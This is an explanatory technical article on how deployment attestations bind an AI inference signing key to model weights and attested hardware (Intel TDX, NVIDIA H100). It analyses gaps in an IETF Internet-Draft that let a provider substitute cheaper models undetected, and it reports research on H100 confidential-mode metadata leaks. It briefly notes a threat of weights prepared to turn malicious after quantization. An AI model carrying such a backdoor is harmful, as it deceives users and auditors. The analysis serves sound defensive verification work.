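# Deployment attestations: how an inference key is tied to a model's weights and to attested hardware

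## The claim that a deployment attestation makes

A deployment attestation is a signed record that ties an inference signing key, the private key that signs a model's outputs, to one running copy of that model. It is meant for customers who want to know which model produced an answer. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) defines the record as also including the model's identity, a hash of its weights (the numbers that training produced) and an attestation from the hardware. The text is an Internet-Draft, a working document rather than a standard.

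Suppose a firm pays for a model with 70 billion parameters and uses it through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. The provider may well run that model, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists what it could run instead: a smaller model of the same family, a fine-tuned variant, a model from another family, or a quantized copy, whose weights have lower numerical precision and take up less memory. Cost is the obvious motive, though a provider under heavy load might also reroute requests to a less busy variant without intending to cheat. A substitution could also happen at a router, an intermediary that many customers use to forward requests to several providers. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a client cannot tell from outside whether the router passed on the provider's response or a substitute.

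Users cannot reliably tell from the answers alone whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to separate the outputs of four open models from those of their 8-bit copies, and accuracy was between about 49 and 52 percent, roughly chance. A provider can also swap the model on only a fraction of requests. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), no single response can reveal this, and an auditor who collects a batch must still allow for the undocumented temperatures, penalties and default prompts that honest providers choose.

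*FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects to relying on a receipt that the provider signs for each answer, because the receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Re-running the computation would be better evidence, but it requires the weights, the full context and the random seed, and the customer of a closed model never has all three. Hardware evidence involves another party, the chip maker. The customer then has to trust the chip maker's root keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through timing, power use and similar signals). A deployment attestation contains both statements from the provider and evidence from the chip, and its value to a sceptical customer depends on which parts of the claim rest on the provider and which on the chip.

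### Hashes, signatures and hardware evidence

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short digest. Changing one byte of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. The weight hash is the digest of a model's weights. For very large models, Sharif proposes a hash tree, in which the provider hashes each layer separately, then hashes the digests together in pairs until one value remains. This value, called the root, changes if any layer changes.

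A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the signed statement is true.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the machine's operating system and the hypervisor that runs its virtual machines cannot read or modify. A confidential VM extends this protection to a whole virtual machine. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are the usual examples. *PAL*M* (2026) notes that ordinary operating systems can run inside a confidential VM without being rewritten.

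Isolation alone does not show an outsider what is running inside. The hardware therefore takes a measurement, a digest of the code or configuration that it loads, and software that has been measured can then measure whatever it loads next. The quote is the CPU's signed statement of these measurements. On Intel TDX, the CPU first issues a local report, then a separate enclave checks the report's integrity and turns it into a quote that outsiders can verify. A quote also has a report data field, which software inside the confidential VM can fill with arbitrary data.

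Most of a language model's arithmetic happens on a GPU, while the program that directs it runs on the CPU, so both need protection. An NVIDIA H100 GPU can issue its own signed statement, called the GPU report, which contains measurements of its firmware and configuration. The quote and the GPU report together are the hardware evidence.

Old evidence still has a valid signature, so an attacker could replay it. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, and expects it back under the signature. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, warn that the values in the evidence may be much older than the signature. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a server that hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the digest in every later attestation. A nonce there proves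 that the server signed recently, but whether the weights in memory still match the digest depends on what the software has done since start-up. A published record cannot contain a nonce from each of its readers, so a customer who wants fresh evidence has to ask the running machine for it.

### Three links, and what happens when one is missing

A deployment attestation claims that a program inside a particular confidential VM holds the inference signing key, runs the weights with the stated hash, and signs with the key only what those weights produce. The first part of the claim links the key to the running environment, the second links the weights to that environment, and the third links the key to the weights. A provider can break any one of these links without writing a false entry in the record.

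A record can be accurate in every entry and still not tie the signing key to the attested environment. Suppose a provider keeps one confidential VM with the advertised model loaded, but stores its signing key on an ordinary gateway machine in front of it. The record lists the public key, the correct weight hash and a genuine quote from the VM. But the gateway sends most prompts to a small model on unprotected hardware and signs the results with the listed key.

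*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes this old trick as the cuckoo attack, in which an untrusted device forwards the checker's messages to a genuine device elsewhere. *PRA-TLS* (2026) calls it a relay attack and attributes it to a mistake by the checker, which verifies signatures and measurements but does not check whether the evidence came from the machine it is communicating with. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the version that threatens confidentiality, in which a client checks a valid service identity and valid attestation evidence that belong to different endpoints, and an adversary reads the prompt on its way to the real service.

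The usual remedy is for software inside the VM to generate the key pair and put a hash of the public key in the report data, so that the chip's signature covers it. This works only as long as the private key stays inside the VM. Gu and colleagues show that an attacker with a copy of a reusable private key can set up a substitute on ordinary hardware, because the evidence remains valid for that key wherever it is used.

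A deployment can keep the key inside the confidential VM and still serve the wrong weights. For example, the provider could hash the full-precision model on a storage server and enter that digest in the record, while the VM loads an 8-bit copy from another disk. The digest is correct for the model named in the record and the quote is real, but the customer gets the quantized model. The quote's launch measurement does not expose the swap. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that on SEV-SNP and TDX this measurement covers the VM's initial memory, and an inference server ordinarily reads its weights from disk after that. The weight hash is therefore only the provider's claim unless measured software inside the VM hashes the weights it actually loads and the result is included in the evidence.

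The link between key and weights is easier to overlook because it can fail inside a genuine environment. A confidential VM might load two models, the large one that the customer pays for and a small one from the same family. The program could hash the large model correctly and keep the signing key inside the VM, but also sign the small model's answers with that key. Better hardware would not prevent this, because the chip attests to the environment as a whole and both models run in it. Only the program determines which outputs are signed, so a customer who wants this link has to know what the program does.

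One way to tighten the claim is to sign a fuller statement for each answer. *KNOX* (2026), a design for running generative models under regulatory supervision, hashes the weights once per run and hashes each input-output pair as it occurs. Its attestation then asserts that the output came from the model with that weight hash, on that input, inside a confidential VM paired with an attested GPU. The assertion still depends on the program that fills it in, which could put a large model's hash beside a small model's text.

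### Who vouches for what

Remote attestation has a standard vocabulary for the parties involved, which Birkholz and colleagues set out for the Internet Engineering Task Force. It defines roles rather than organisations, which is useful here because a model provider can hold several roles.

| Role | Task | Who plays it when a provider serves a model |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The confidential VM and its GPU |
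| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce and sign sound evidence | Intel or AMD for the quote, NVIDIA for the GPU report |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the known-good digests | The chip makers for firmware, the builder of the VM image for software, the model's owner for weights |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with endorsements and reference values | The customer's own software, an outside service, or the provider |
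| Relying party | Decides whether to trust the deployment | The customer |

The attester here is what the architecture calls a composite device. Each part produces evidence about itself, and a lead attester, in this case the confidential VM, collects the evidence and reports how the parts fit together. That last step is necessary because a quote and a GPU report from two unrelated machines would each have a valid signature, even though the VM was not using that GPU.

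Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for a verdict to reach the relying party. The attester can obtain a signed verdict from a verifier and present it like a passport, or the relying party can receive the raw evidence and pass it to a verifier of its own choosing, as in a background check. A deployment attestation that includes the quote permits the background check. But a customer who checks only the provider's signature on the record, without checking the quote, is in effect relying on the provider as verifier.

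The reference values raise a similar difficulty. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes the model owner, the service provider and the data owner (here, the customer). When an independent company hosts an open-weight model, someone other than the host can supply the expected hash. But a developer that serves its own closed model is both owner and provider, so the expected hash comes from the party being checked. Imamura's threat model addresses this case by treating the developer as a possible adversary who may present forged or stale reference values.

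### Genuine hardware, expected software, expected weights

Providers often say that a model "runs in a TEE", but this claim covers much less than the customer is asking about.

A protected key, called the attestation key, signs the quote or the GPU report. To check that the hardware is genuine, the verifier follows this key's certificates back to the chip maker. Anyone who rents a confidential VM can pass this check, whatever they load into it.

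A verifier checks that the software is the expected software by comparing its measurements with reference values. A match shows that a particular image started up. Xie and colleagues stress that this establishes the code's identity and not its good behaviour, and that a measurement identifies known-good code only if somebody has audited the source and others can rebuild the same image from it. For example, an inference server whose code secretly picks the cheaper model would still produce the same measurement every time it started.

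*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful attestation as giving the relying party evidence that the remote system launched with the approved software in a genuine TEE. This evidence does not cover a weights file that the server reads later, unless the approved software checks the file.

Cai and colleagues sketch a server in which the chip's launch measurement covers the operating system's kernel, start-up files and command line. A program among the start-up files then verifies the disk, and the inference program on that disk verifies the hash of the weights, so that a given model name always goes with the same hash. Each step relies on the one before it, so if the start-up program skips the disk check, an altered inference program can report any weight hash and the quote will still verify.

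Cai and colleagues require the inference program to be open source, so that outsiders can inspect it, but they allow the weights to stay private. If the model is open, anyone can compute the expected hash from the published files. Customers of a closed model can confirm that the hash behind the model's name has not changed since the last check, but they must trust the provider about which model the hash came from.

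## What the written specification puts in the record

The definition of a deployment attestation given above comes from Sharif's Internet-Draft, which also sets out the record's fields, the keys that sign it and the checks a customer should run. Version 00 is dated 31 March 2026, and Sharif, its only author, works at CyberSecAI, a London company. Anyone may submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The "Standards Track" label in the header shows the author's intention and does not mean that the IETF has approved the draft.

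The fields and steps described here are those of version 00, which was due to expire on 2 October 2026. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months at most. Version 01 replaced it on 27 August, according to the IETF's directory of current drafts as of 18 November 2026. Six other drafts by the same author have timestamps within about five minutes of version 01, which suggests a batch renewal, but its text may differ from that of version 00.

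When an IETF working group adopts a draft, the file name changes to begin with "draft-ietf". This draft's file name still has the author's surname in that position, and no outside review of it seems to have appeared. The attestation architecture of Birkholz and colleagues received more scrutiny. Emery reviewed it in *Secdir last call review of draft-ietf-rats-architecture-21* for the IETF's security directorate, which aims to review every document on its way to approval.

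### The fields of the record

The record is a JSON object, which is text made up of named fields and their values. The table shows an example record for a 70-billion-parameter model, here called Heron. The values are invented, and the digests are shortened.

| Field | Invented value | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| `attestation_type`, `version` | deployment, 1.0 | The kind of record and the version of the format |
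| `deployment_id` | heron-eu-07 | The provider's name for this running copy |
| `model_id` | heron-70b-2026-04 | The provider's name for the model |
| `weight_hash` | 9c41… | The digest of the deployed weights |
| `weight_attestation_hash` | e07b… | The digest of an earlier record that describes those weights |
| `inference_key_id` | heron-key-31 | A label for the inference signing key |
| `inference_public_key` | two coordinates, x and y | The public half of that key |
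| `hardware_attestation` | "nvidia-h100-confidential" and a block of encoded bytes | The platform's name and a quote |
| `jwks_endpoint` | an address on the provider's site | The place where the provider publishes its public keys |
| `deployment_timestamp` | 4 May 2026, 09:00 UTC | The time of deployment |
| `issuer` | deployment-ca | The name of the signer |
| `signature` | a block of encoded bytes | A signature over the record, made with ECDSA P-256, a common signature scheme |

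Most of these values come from the provider, which names the model and the deployment and computes both hashes. A customer can check one thing about the public key, whether it verifies the signatures on the model's answers. Only the quote comes from another source, the chip.

Sharif's example fills that field with a platform name and an encoded quote, but the draft does not explain what the quote should contain or who should examine it. The platform in the example is an NVIDIA GPU, and the record has no separate field for evidence from the CPU, where the program that signs the answers would normally run. A provider could put both a CPU quote and a GPU report in the one field, but customers' software would need a defined layout to read them, and the draft does not provide one.

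The record has no field for the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), the sampling settings or a measurement of the inference program. The last omission is the most serious, because the program determines which model's outputs the key signs. Yet according to the draft's abstract, the framework ties each output to a model version, training data and "deployment configuration".

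A deployment attestation records when the deployment started but has no expiry date, so a customer who finds one cannot tell from it whether the deployment is still running. By contrast, *ATTP* (Sharif, 2026), a draft about how far to trust autonomous AI agents, requires each agent's signed "passport" to expire within 365 days.

Internet standards use capitalised words such as MUST and SHOULD to distinguish requirements from recommendations. Apart from the standard paragraph that explains these words, the model draft uses MUST once, to require customers to reject outputs signed with a revoked key. If a provider left out the quote, the result would not fit the draft's definition of a deployment attestation, but the provider would not violate any explicit requirement.

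### The chain around the record

Sharif places the deployment attestation in a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to a single answer. Each record is supposed to contain a hash of the one before it, so that altering an earlier record breaks the link.

The chain starts with a record of the training corpus. The developer hashes every document and combines the digests in a hash tree. The signed record contains the root of the tree, the number of documents and tokens, a statement about licences and the result of screening for poisoned documents. The developer can use the tree to prove that a particular document belonged to the corpus without revealing the others. But the record does not show that the training run used this corpus, or that it used nothing else. The statement about licences is equally hard to check, since it consists mainly of a field set to "true" and a list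 of licence types.

The record of the weights comes next and contains the model's name and version, architecture, number of parameters and weight hash. The draft gives two ways to compute this hash. The developer can join all the weight tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up the model) in "canonical order" and hash the result, or build a tree from one digest per layer.

The draft does not define "canonical order", which could mean alphabetical order by tensor name, the order in the file or the order in which the model uses the tensors. It also does not specify how to write the numbers as bytes. It cites a standard way to build the tree for the training data but not for the weights. Two honest people could therefore hash the same open model and get different digests, so a customer who computed a hash from the published files could not treat a mismatch as proof of cheating. Unlike the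 deployment attestation, the weight record at least has a field that names the hashing method.

An optional quantization record contains the hashes of the original and quantized weights, the name and hash of the tool that converted them, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Verifiers can reject a copy with unusually large errors, though the draft leaves the thresholds to implementers. Customers of a closed model cannot recompute the errors because they have neither set of weights.

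Small errors would not rule out tampering. The draft lists the threat of a model that behaves well at full precision but maliciously after quantization. If an attacker had prepared the full-precision weights to do this, ordinary rounding might be enough to bring out the malicious behaviour, and the error figures would then look normal.

The deployment attestation follows, with a hash of either the weight record or the quantization record. The last element of the chain is the signature on each answer. The inference engine, the program that runs the model, assembles a payload with ten fields:

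- hashes of the request and the output
- the model's name, its version and the weight hash
- the deployment's name and the key's label
- a timestamp, a nonce and a sequence number

The provider signs the payload and sends the signature in an HTTP header, one of the labelled lines that accompany a web response. If the answer arrives in pieces, as chatbot answers usually do, the signature comes at the end. The customer may therefore read the whole text before they can check any of it, unless the provider also signs each piece, which the draft allows.

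This last link is weaker than the others because the payload contains the deployment's name but no hash of the deployment attestation, despite the rule that each record should contain a hash of the one before it. A provider could issue two attestations under the name heron-eu-07, with different keys or quotes, and later show an auditor whichever one suited it.

### How the provider manages and publishes its keys

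The draft arranges the provider's keys in three tiers. A root key lasts for years and stays in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs on request without releasing the key. The root key signs the model signing keys, one for each family of models. These last for months and sign the weight records and deployment attestations. Each deployment generates its own inference signing key, which lasts for days or weeks and signs the model's answers.

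Sharif does not specify where the inference signing key must be generated or stored. The draft's security section mentions HSMs, TPMs (small security chips built into many computers) and TEEs as protected storage for signing keys. All three make a key hard to steal, but they are not equally useful to a customer who doubts the provider. An HSM signs whatever an authorised program sends it, so it would not prevent the gateway substitution described earlier.

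The provider publishes the public keys at a fixed address on its site, in a standard format for lists of keys called a JSON Web Key Set (JWKS). According to the draft, this lets customers verify outputs without contacting the provider directly. But the provider runs the server at that address, and the draft describes no independent copy. The provider could give two customers different lists, and neither would notice unless they compared them.

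Providers should replace inference signing keys at least once a month. They add the new key to the list before using it and leave the old one there for a recommended 30 days, then move it to their own archive. To check an answer from three months ago, a customer needs a saved copy of the key or has to ask the provider for it.

If someone steals a key, the provider removes it from the list at once and publishes a signed notice at a second address. Customers who look for the key will not find it and must reject the outputs signed with it. But retired keys disappear from the list too, and neither of the draft's verification procedures includes checking the notices, so a customer who follows either one cannot tell whether a missing key was stolen or retired.

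Revocation also weakens the draft's claim that a provider cannot deny having produced a particular output for a particular request. Sharif bases this claim on the payload's hashes of both the request and the output, but a provider could disown an embarrassing answer by declaring that a thief had the key. A timestamp from an independent service could show that the signature predated the alleged theft. The draft mentions such services, but the payload has no field for their timestamps.

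### One response through both checks

Suppose a customer asks Heron to summarise a clause in a lease, and the answer arrives on 6 May 2026 at 14:30 UTC. The payload records this time as 1778077800, the number of seconds since the start of 1970. The inference engine has hashed the prompt (51d8…) and the answer (c3f6…), added the weight hash 9c41… and the other fields, and signed the payload with heron-key-31.

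The draft's consumer check has eight steps. The customer's software reads the key's label from the headers, downloads the provider's key list and finds the key with that label. It then has to rebuild the signed payload from the response. The headers supply the key's label, the model's name, the weight hash, the timestamp, the nonce and the sequence number, and the software can hash the prompt and the answer itself. But the headers omit the model version and the deployment's name. The version appears in the weight record, which the software could find through the deployment attestation, but it needs the deployment's name to find the attestation. The draft also gives no address for fetching either record.

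Even if the provider's documentation supplies the missing values, the software still has to reproduce the exact bytes that the provider signed. A program can write the same JSON object with different spacing or field order, which changes the bytes. *ATTP*, Sharif's draft about AI agents, requires a standard rule that gives each object only one written form, but the model draft has no such rule.

The draft is also unclear about what counts as the "input prompt". The provider may have added a system prompt to the text the customer sent. If the provider hashed the combined text, the customer could not reproduce the hash, because it knows only what it sent. The draft also implies that the request hash is optional, but doesn't explain how the customer would know whether the provider included it.

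Once the two sides have settled these details privately, the signature on the lease summary verifies. The software then checks that the timestamp falls within the recommended 300 seconds and that it has not seen the nonce before. It can optionally compare 9c41… with a list of known-good hashes, though the draft does not specify who should compile the list. The nonce protects against less here than in remote attestation because the provider's server, not the customer, chooses it. It lets the customer notice a repeated response but does not show that the quote is recent.

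An auditor investigating the same answer in August would use the full-chain check, which the draft recommends for purposes such as a regulatory audit. That check starts by repeating the consumer check. By August, the 300-second window will have closed and heron-key-31 will probably no longer be on the key list, so an auditor who followed the text literally would have to reject the answer.

A more flexible auditor would carry on, retrieving the attestation for heron-eu-07, verifying its signature and confirming that its weight hash matches the one in the signed payload (both are 9c41…). The auditor would then retrieve the weight record, check that its digest is e07b…, verify its signature and do the same for the training record. If Heron were quantized, e07b… would be the digest of a quantization record, which the procedure has no step for.

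The most surprising omission is that no step compares the public key in the deployment attestation with the key that verified the answer, even though the attestation's purpose is to tie a key to a deployment. Suppose the provider also runs a small model whose key, heron-key-32, is on the same list. That deployment could sign its own answer with heron-key-32 but put the name heron-eu-07 and the weight hash 9c41… in the payload. Every step of the full-chain check would succeed, and the auditor would never have to look at the key in the attestation.

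The procedure also never compares the weight hash in the deployment attestation with the one in the weight record. It checks only that the attestation points to an intact weight record, which could describe a different model. No step in the full-chain check compares times either. In the draft's own example, the answer has a timestamp from March 2024, two years before the deployment that supposedly produced it.

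A competent implementer would probably notice and fix most of these problems. The records already contain the values needed for the missing comparisons, and a few sentences could specify the byte format and the missing headers.

### The missing check on the hardware evidence

Neither procedure includes examining the quote. The customer and the auditor verify the provider's signatures, but nobody follows the attestation key's certificates back to the chip maker or compares a measurement with a reference value. Heron's provider could fill the field with random bytes, and the lease summary would still pass both checks.

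*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, differs on this point. It specifies a signed receipt for answers from confidential AI services. It classifies the receipt as evidence rather than a verdict and requires a verifier to appraise the platform attestation the receipt refers to.

Adding the same step to Sharif's procedures would not be enough, because the draft does not require the quote to contain the public key, the weight hash or a nonce. A provider could comply fully with the draft using a quote from an unrelated confidential VM. The record also contains no reference values and no pointer to them.

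These omissions are hard to reconcile with the draft's list of threats, which includes a provider that silently replaces a model with a cheaper one and a provider that falsifies the time of an answer. The security section covers leaks from signing keys, misuse of the signing service, hash collisions, quantum computers, theft of the root key and false timestamps, but not a provider that uses its own valid keys to sign a false weight hash.

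### What the provider's signature proves

Suppose Heron's provider had loaded an 8-bit copy on 4 May but entered the hash of the full-precision weights in the deployment attestation. The inference engine would put the same hash, 9c41…, in every payload. The signatures would verify and the hashes would match, so each check would give the same result as for an honest provider.

The signature on the lease summary therefore shows only that someone with the provider's key asserted that this answer to this prompt came from the model with weight hash 9c41…. The chip supports that assertion only if someone checks the quote and the quote is connected to the key and the weights.

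Such a statement is still useful against tampering by intermediaries. If a router changed the answer on its way to the customer, the signature would no longer be valid. The draft's defence is sound as long as the customer gets the key list from the provider and refuses unsigned answers, and the two sides agree on the bytes to sign.

The signature also makes it harder for a provider to change its account of which model produced an answer. Flores (2026) complains in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* that this account now comes only from the provider, afterwards and at its own discretion. If the provider signs its account with every answer, a court or regulator that later obtains its internal logs can compare them with what it told the customer. The account still comes from the provider, but the provider can no longer adjust it to fit the dispute.

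Signing schemes of this kind depend on reputation. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes the usual reasoning. A signature ties the author's identity to a claim, the consumer decides beforehand whether to trust that author, and an author caught lying loses trust. This works reasonably well for a file that people download, because anyone can hash the file and expose a false digest. But an API customer never receives the weights, and Cai and colleagues' classifiers could not tell an 8-bit copy's answers from the original's. A provider that signed a false weight hash might therefore never be caught or lose trust.

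## What the H100 attestation report proves

In Sharif's example record, the hardware evidence from an NVIDIA H100 is the only part that the provider cannot produce with its own keys. NVIDIA explains how to check a GPU report but publishes much less about how the chip creates one. Many of the details come from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University. The team added monitoring code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver software, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared its findings with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

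### From a fused key to a signed report

During manufacturing, NVIDIA fuses a unique private key, the device identity key, into each H100. The key cannot be changed afterwards, and NVIDIA issues a certificate that identifies the key's holder as a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

The GPU signs its reports with a second key pair, the attestation key, rather than with the identity key. When the GPU starts, its small internal processors check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The GPU then derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of some of this firmware, and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it. A GPU that starts with different firmware should therefore derive a different attestation key. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results its verification software returns, includes a check that the firmware identifier in the attestation key's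 certificate matches the report.

It is not clear which processor handles attestation. An NVIDIA talk named the Foundation Security Processor, while the company's patents name another processor, SEC2. Gu, Valdez and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to security, since both are inside the part of the chip that users have to trust anyway.

Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA:

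| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | Contains the public key that verifies the report |
| Device identity | The GPU | Identifies this chip as a genuine NVIDIA GPU |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's driver | Verifies the device identity certificate |
| Model | NVIDIA's driver | Connects the provisioner to the root |
| Root | NVIDIA's driver, but the verifier uses its own copy | Anchors the chain |

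The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because a malicious driver could supply a false root with a false chain below it.

After validating the certificate chain, the verifier sends a nonce and requests the report. The GPU returns 64 measurement records, each with a format label, a size and a digest, along with a block of data that identifies the firmware and driver versions. It signs the report with the attestation key.

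NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference value service lists what the GPU measures: the hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the hardware after initialisation, some settings that can change while the GPU runs, the low-level code the driver loads onto the chip, and some signed proprietary data. The list does not include the user's program or the contents of the GPU's memory.

### How a verifier checks the report

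NVIDIA runs three online services for checking GPU reports. The verifier uses the first, a certificate status service, to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. If NVIDIA has only put a certificate on hold, the verification software adds a warning to its results, and the customer needs a policy for handling it.

The second service distributes reference integrity manifests, files that contain NVIDIA's reference values. The verifier reads the version numbers in the report and downloads two manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the GPU board). It checks NVIDIA's signature on each, then compares the measurements in the report with the permitted values. Anyone can query this service, according to a page on the IETF wiki.

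The manifests reveal little about what the GPU has measured. The example entries in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* have names such as "Measurement_0" and "Measurement_1", each followed by a digest. A customer can confirm that a measurement has an NVIDIA-approved value without learning which component it describes. The firmware is also closed source, so outsiders cannot rebuild it and calculate the expected digests themselves.

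A match shows that NVIDIA released the firmware, but not that it is the latest version. A careful customer would also compare the version numbers with NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which lists the supported combinations and the status of their manifests.

A mismatch does not prove tampering either. On some Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100), NVIDIA permanently disables faulty memory channels so the chip can stay in use. This repair changes the measurements, and NVIDIA warns that it can cause genuine GPUs to fail attestation with some driver versions.

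The third service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), checks the GPU report for the customer. According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and NVIDIA, NRAS takes the report as input, calls the manifest service and returns a signed token with the results. A customer who relies on NRAS therefore makes NVIDIA the verifier as well as the endorser and reference value provider.

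NVIDIA's verification software can also run inside the confidential VM. This suits a company that rents a GPU and wants to check that the GPU is genuine before sending it data. An API customer is in a weaker position, because the provider built the VM and the customer sees only what the provider passes on. To verify the GPU independently, the customer needs a fresh attestation report or a fresh token signed by NRAS.

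### The switch to the ready state

If the checks succeed, software in the VM can switch the GPU to its ready state. In full confidential mode, NVIDIA's driver blocks all work on the GPU until this happens.

The "GPU-Ready" bit gives the customer no evidence that anyone checked the GPU. NVIDIA (2025) explains in its August release notes that either the attestation software or the user can set the bit, so an operator could skip the checks and set it by hand. The attestation report also does not show whether the GPU is ready, as the security company CENSUS found in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). The ready state does help a careful operator avoid using an unchecked GPU by accident.

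NVIDIA also offers a developer mode, in which the ready bit is already set when the GPU starts. A GPU in this mode fails attestation, so a customer who verifies the report would notice.

### What a valid report leaves out

NVIDIA says GPU attestation proves that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware, and checks that it operates in a secure, isolated environment. A valid report supports these claims if the customer trusts NVIDIA's keys and firmware. The current version of *GPU Claims* has no separate entry for confidential mode, so the verifier has to infer the mode from whether the GPU's measured configuration matches the manifests.

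The other entries in that list include the GPU's model and unique identifier, the firmware and driver versions, the nonce, and the secure boot and debugging entries. None of them identifies the program that ran, the weights it loaded or the key that signs the model's outputs.

Suppose Heron's provider loads the full-precision model on Monday and the 8-bit copy on Tuesday, then uses the same GPU to generate images on Wednesday. If the firmware and the GPU's configuration stay the same, the GPU report will pass the same checks on all three days. A customer could verify every certificate and measurement and still have no evidence about which model was in the GPU's memory.

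This gap is hard to avoid because the GPU usually receives the weights after the report is produced. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, after which the VM can receive secrets such as the key that decrypts a model. Repeating the attestation later would confirm the firmware and configuration again, but the GPU would still not measure the weights.

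The report also does not cover the driver that runs on the CPU, even though one of the two manifests is called the driver manifest. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user describes loading a modified driver and finding that the manifest check still passed. A reply explains that the measurements cover the firmware the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the driver.

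### Why the GPU needs a confidential VM

The driver runs on the CPU, controls the GPU, and holds the keys that protect the GPU's traffic. The inference program, which decides what to load and which answers to sign, also runs on the CPU. Intel states in its documentation that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE and relies on a confidential VM.

The CPU's evidence therefore has to cover the driver. CENSUS suggests two Linux mechanisms: IMA, which measures files as the system uses them, and dm-verity, which checks a disk against a known hash. Without such a check, a provider could install a driver that leaks the GPU's session keys, and the GPU report would still be valid.

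The driver and the GPU communicate over PCIe, the connection between the processor and its expansion cards. Someone who controls the host machine can watch or alter this traffic, so the two sides set up an encrypted session using a standard called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). It works as follows:

1. The driver, inside the confidential VM, starts an SPDM handshake with the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip.
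2. The handshake gives both sides a shared master secret.
3. Both sides derive separate keys from this secret for different kinds of traffic and, where data flows both ways, for each direction.
4. The sender encrypts or signs the data and places it in a staging buffer, an area of memory that the host can also access.
5. The receiver copies the data into its protected memory and decrypts it or checks its signature.

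Gu, Valdez and colleagues counted 44 derived keys. The GPU System Processor and SEC2 use six each, and the eight copy engines, which move large amounts of data, use the other 32. CENSUS also counted 44 keys in use, so the total is fairly reliable.

All of these keys protect traffic between the driver and the GPU, and none of them is the inference signing key. The customer takes no part in the SPDM session and cannot use it to check an answer. The session can stop the host from reading or changing the weights on their way to the GPU, but it does not check whether they are the right weights.

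### What the researchers found in the traffic

Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested one H100 at a time, attached to a confidential VM on an AMD server. They first examined the firewall that confidential mode puts between the host and the GPU's control registers. Their program read the whole 16 MB register space, four bytes at a time, with confidential mode off and then on. With the mode on, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero, and 1,042 locations returned something other than zero or an error code. NVIDIA has not published what most registers do, so the team could not tell whether these locations pose a risk and asked the company to explain them.

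The team then studied six kinds of traffic between the VM and the GPU and found that encryption protected most of the contents but left some metadata unprotected, such as queue positions and completion signals.

| Traffic | What the team found | What the host could do |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Encrypted contents, but readable queue data | Follow the activity, and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop commands |
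| Memory transfers through the same processor | Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than small ones | Estimate the size of a transfer |
| Memory fault reports | Encrypted contents, but a visible position counter | Notice when a fault occurs (a low risk, because faults are rare) |
| Management of memory shared by the CPU and GPU | Unprotected queue data in the channel that sets up the others | Try to redirect execution, though signed commands may prevent this |
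| Erasure of GPU memory | Signed but readable commands, and unprotected completion signals | Watch the erasure and tamper with the completion signals |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on its GPUs | Unknown, because the main software is closed source | Unknown |

An attacker on the host could easily exploit the first of these weaknesses to watch the GPU. The command queue has a table of memory addresses, and the first entry is the table's own address. The attacker could search memory for a page that began with its own address, then use the table to locate every element in the queue.

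None of these experiments recovered a prompt or any weights. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata as well. These leaks matter mainly to a customer or provider who distrusts the company that owns the machine. A provider that wanted to substitute a cheaper model would not need them, because its software inside the VM chooses which weights to load.

The last row of the table matters most for inference because CUDA carries the weights and the program's data to the GPU. The researchers saw the CUDA software request keys for the copy engines and SEC2, and they intercepted its calls to an encryption library. But they could not follow the data the whole way, and they call their account of how CUDA protects it "reasoned speculation". They also could not see the firmware running inside the GPU. A customer therefore has to trust NVIDIA's closed software to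 protect the weights and prompts on this route.

### A trial on Google Cloud

In April 2025, CENSUS reported on its tests of whether the CPU and GPU checks work together on Google Cloud. It used early-access machines that paired H100 GPUs with TDX-enabled Intel CPUs. Both kinds of attestation worked largely as expected, but Intel's service for checking them together did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS combined the two sets of evidence itself.

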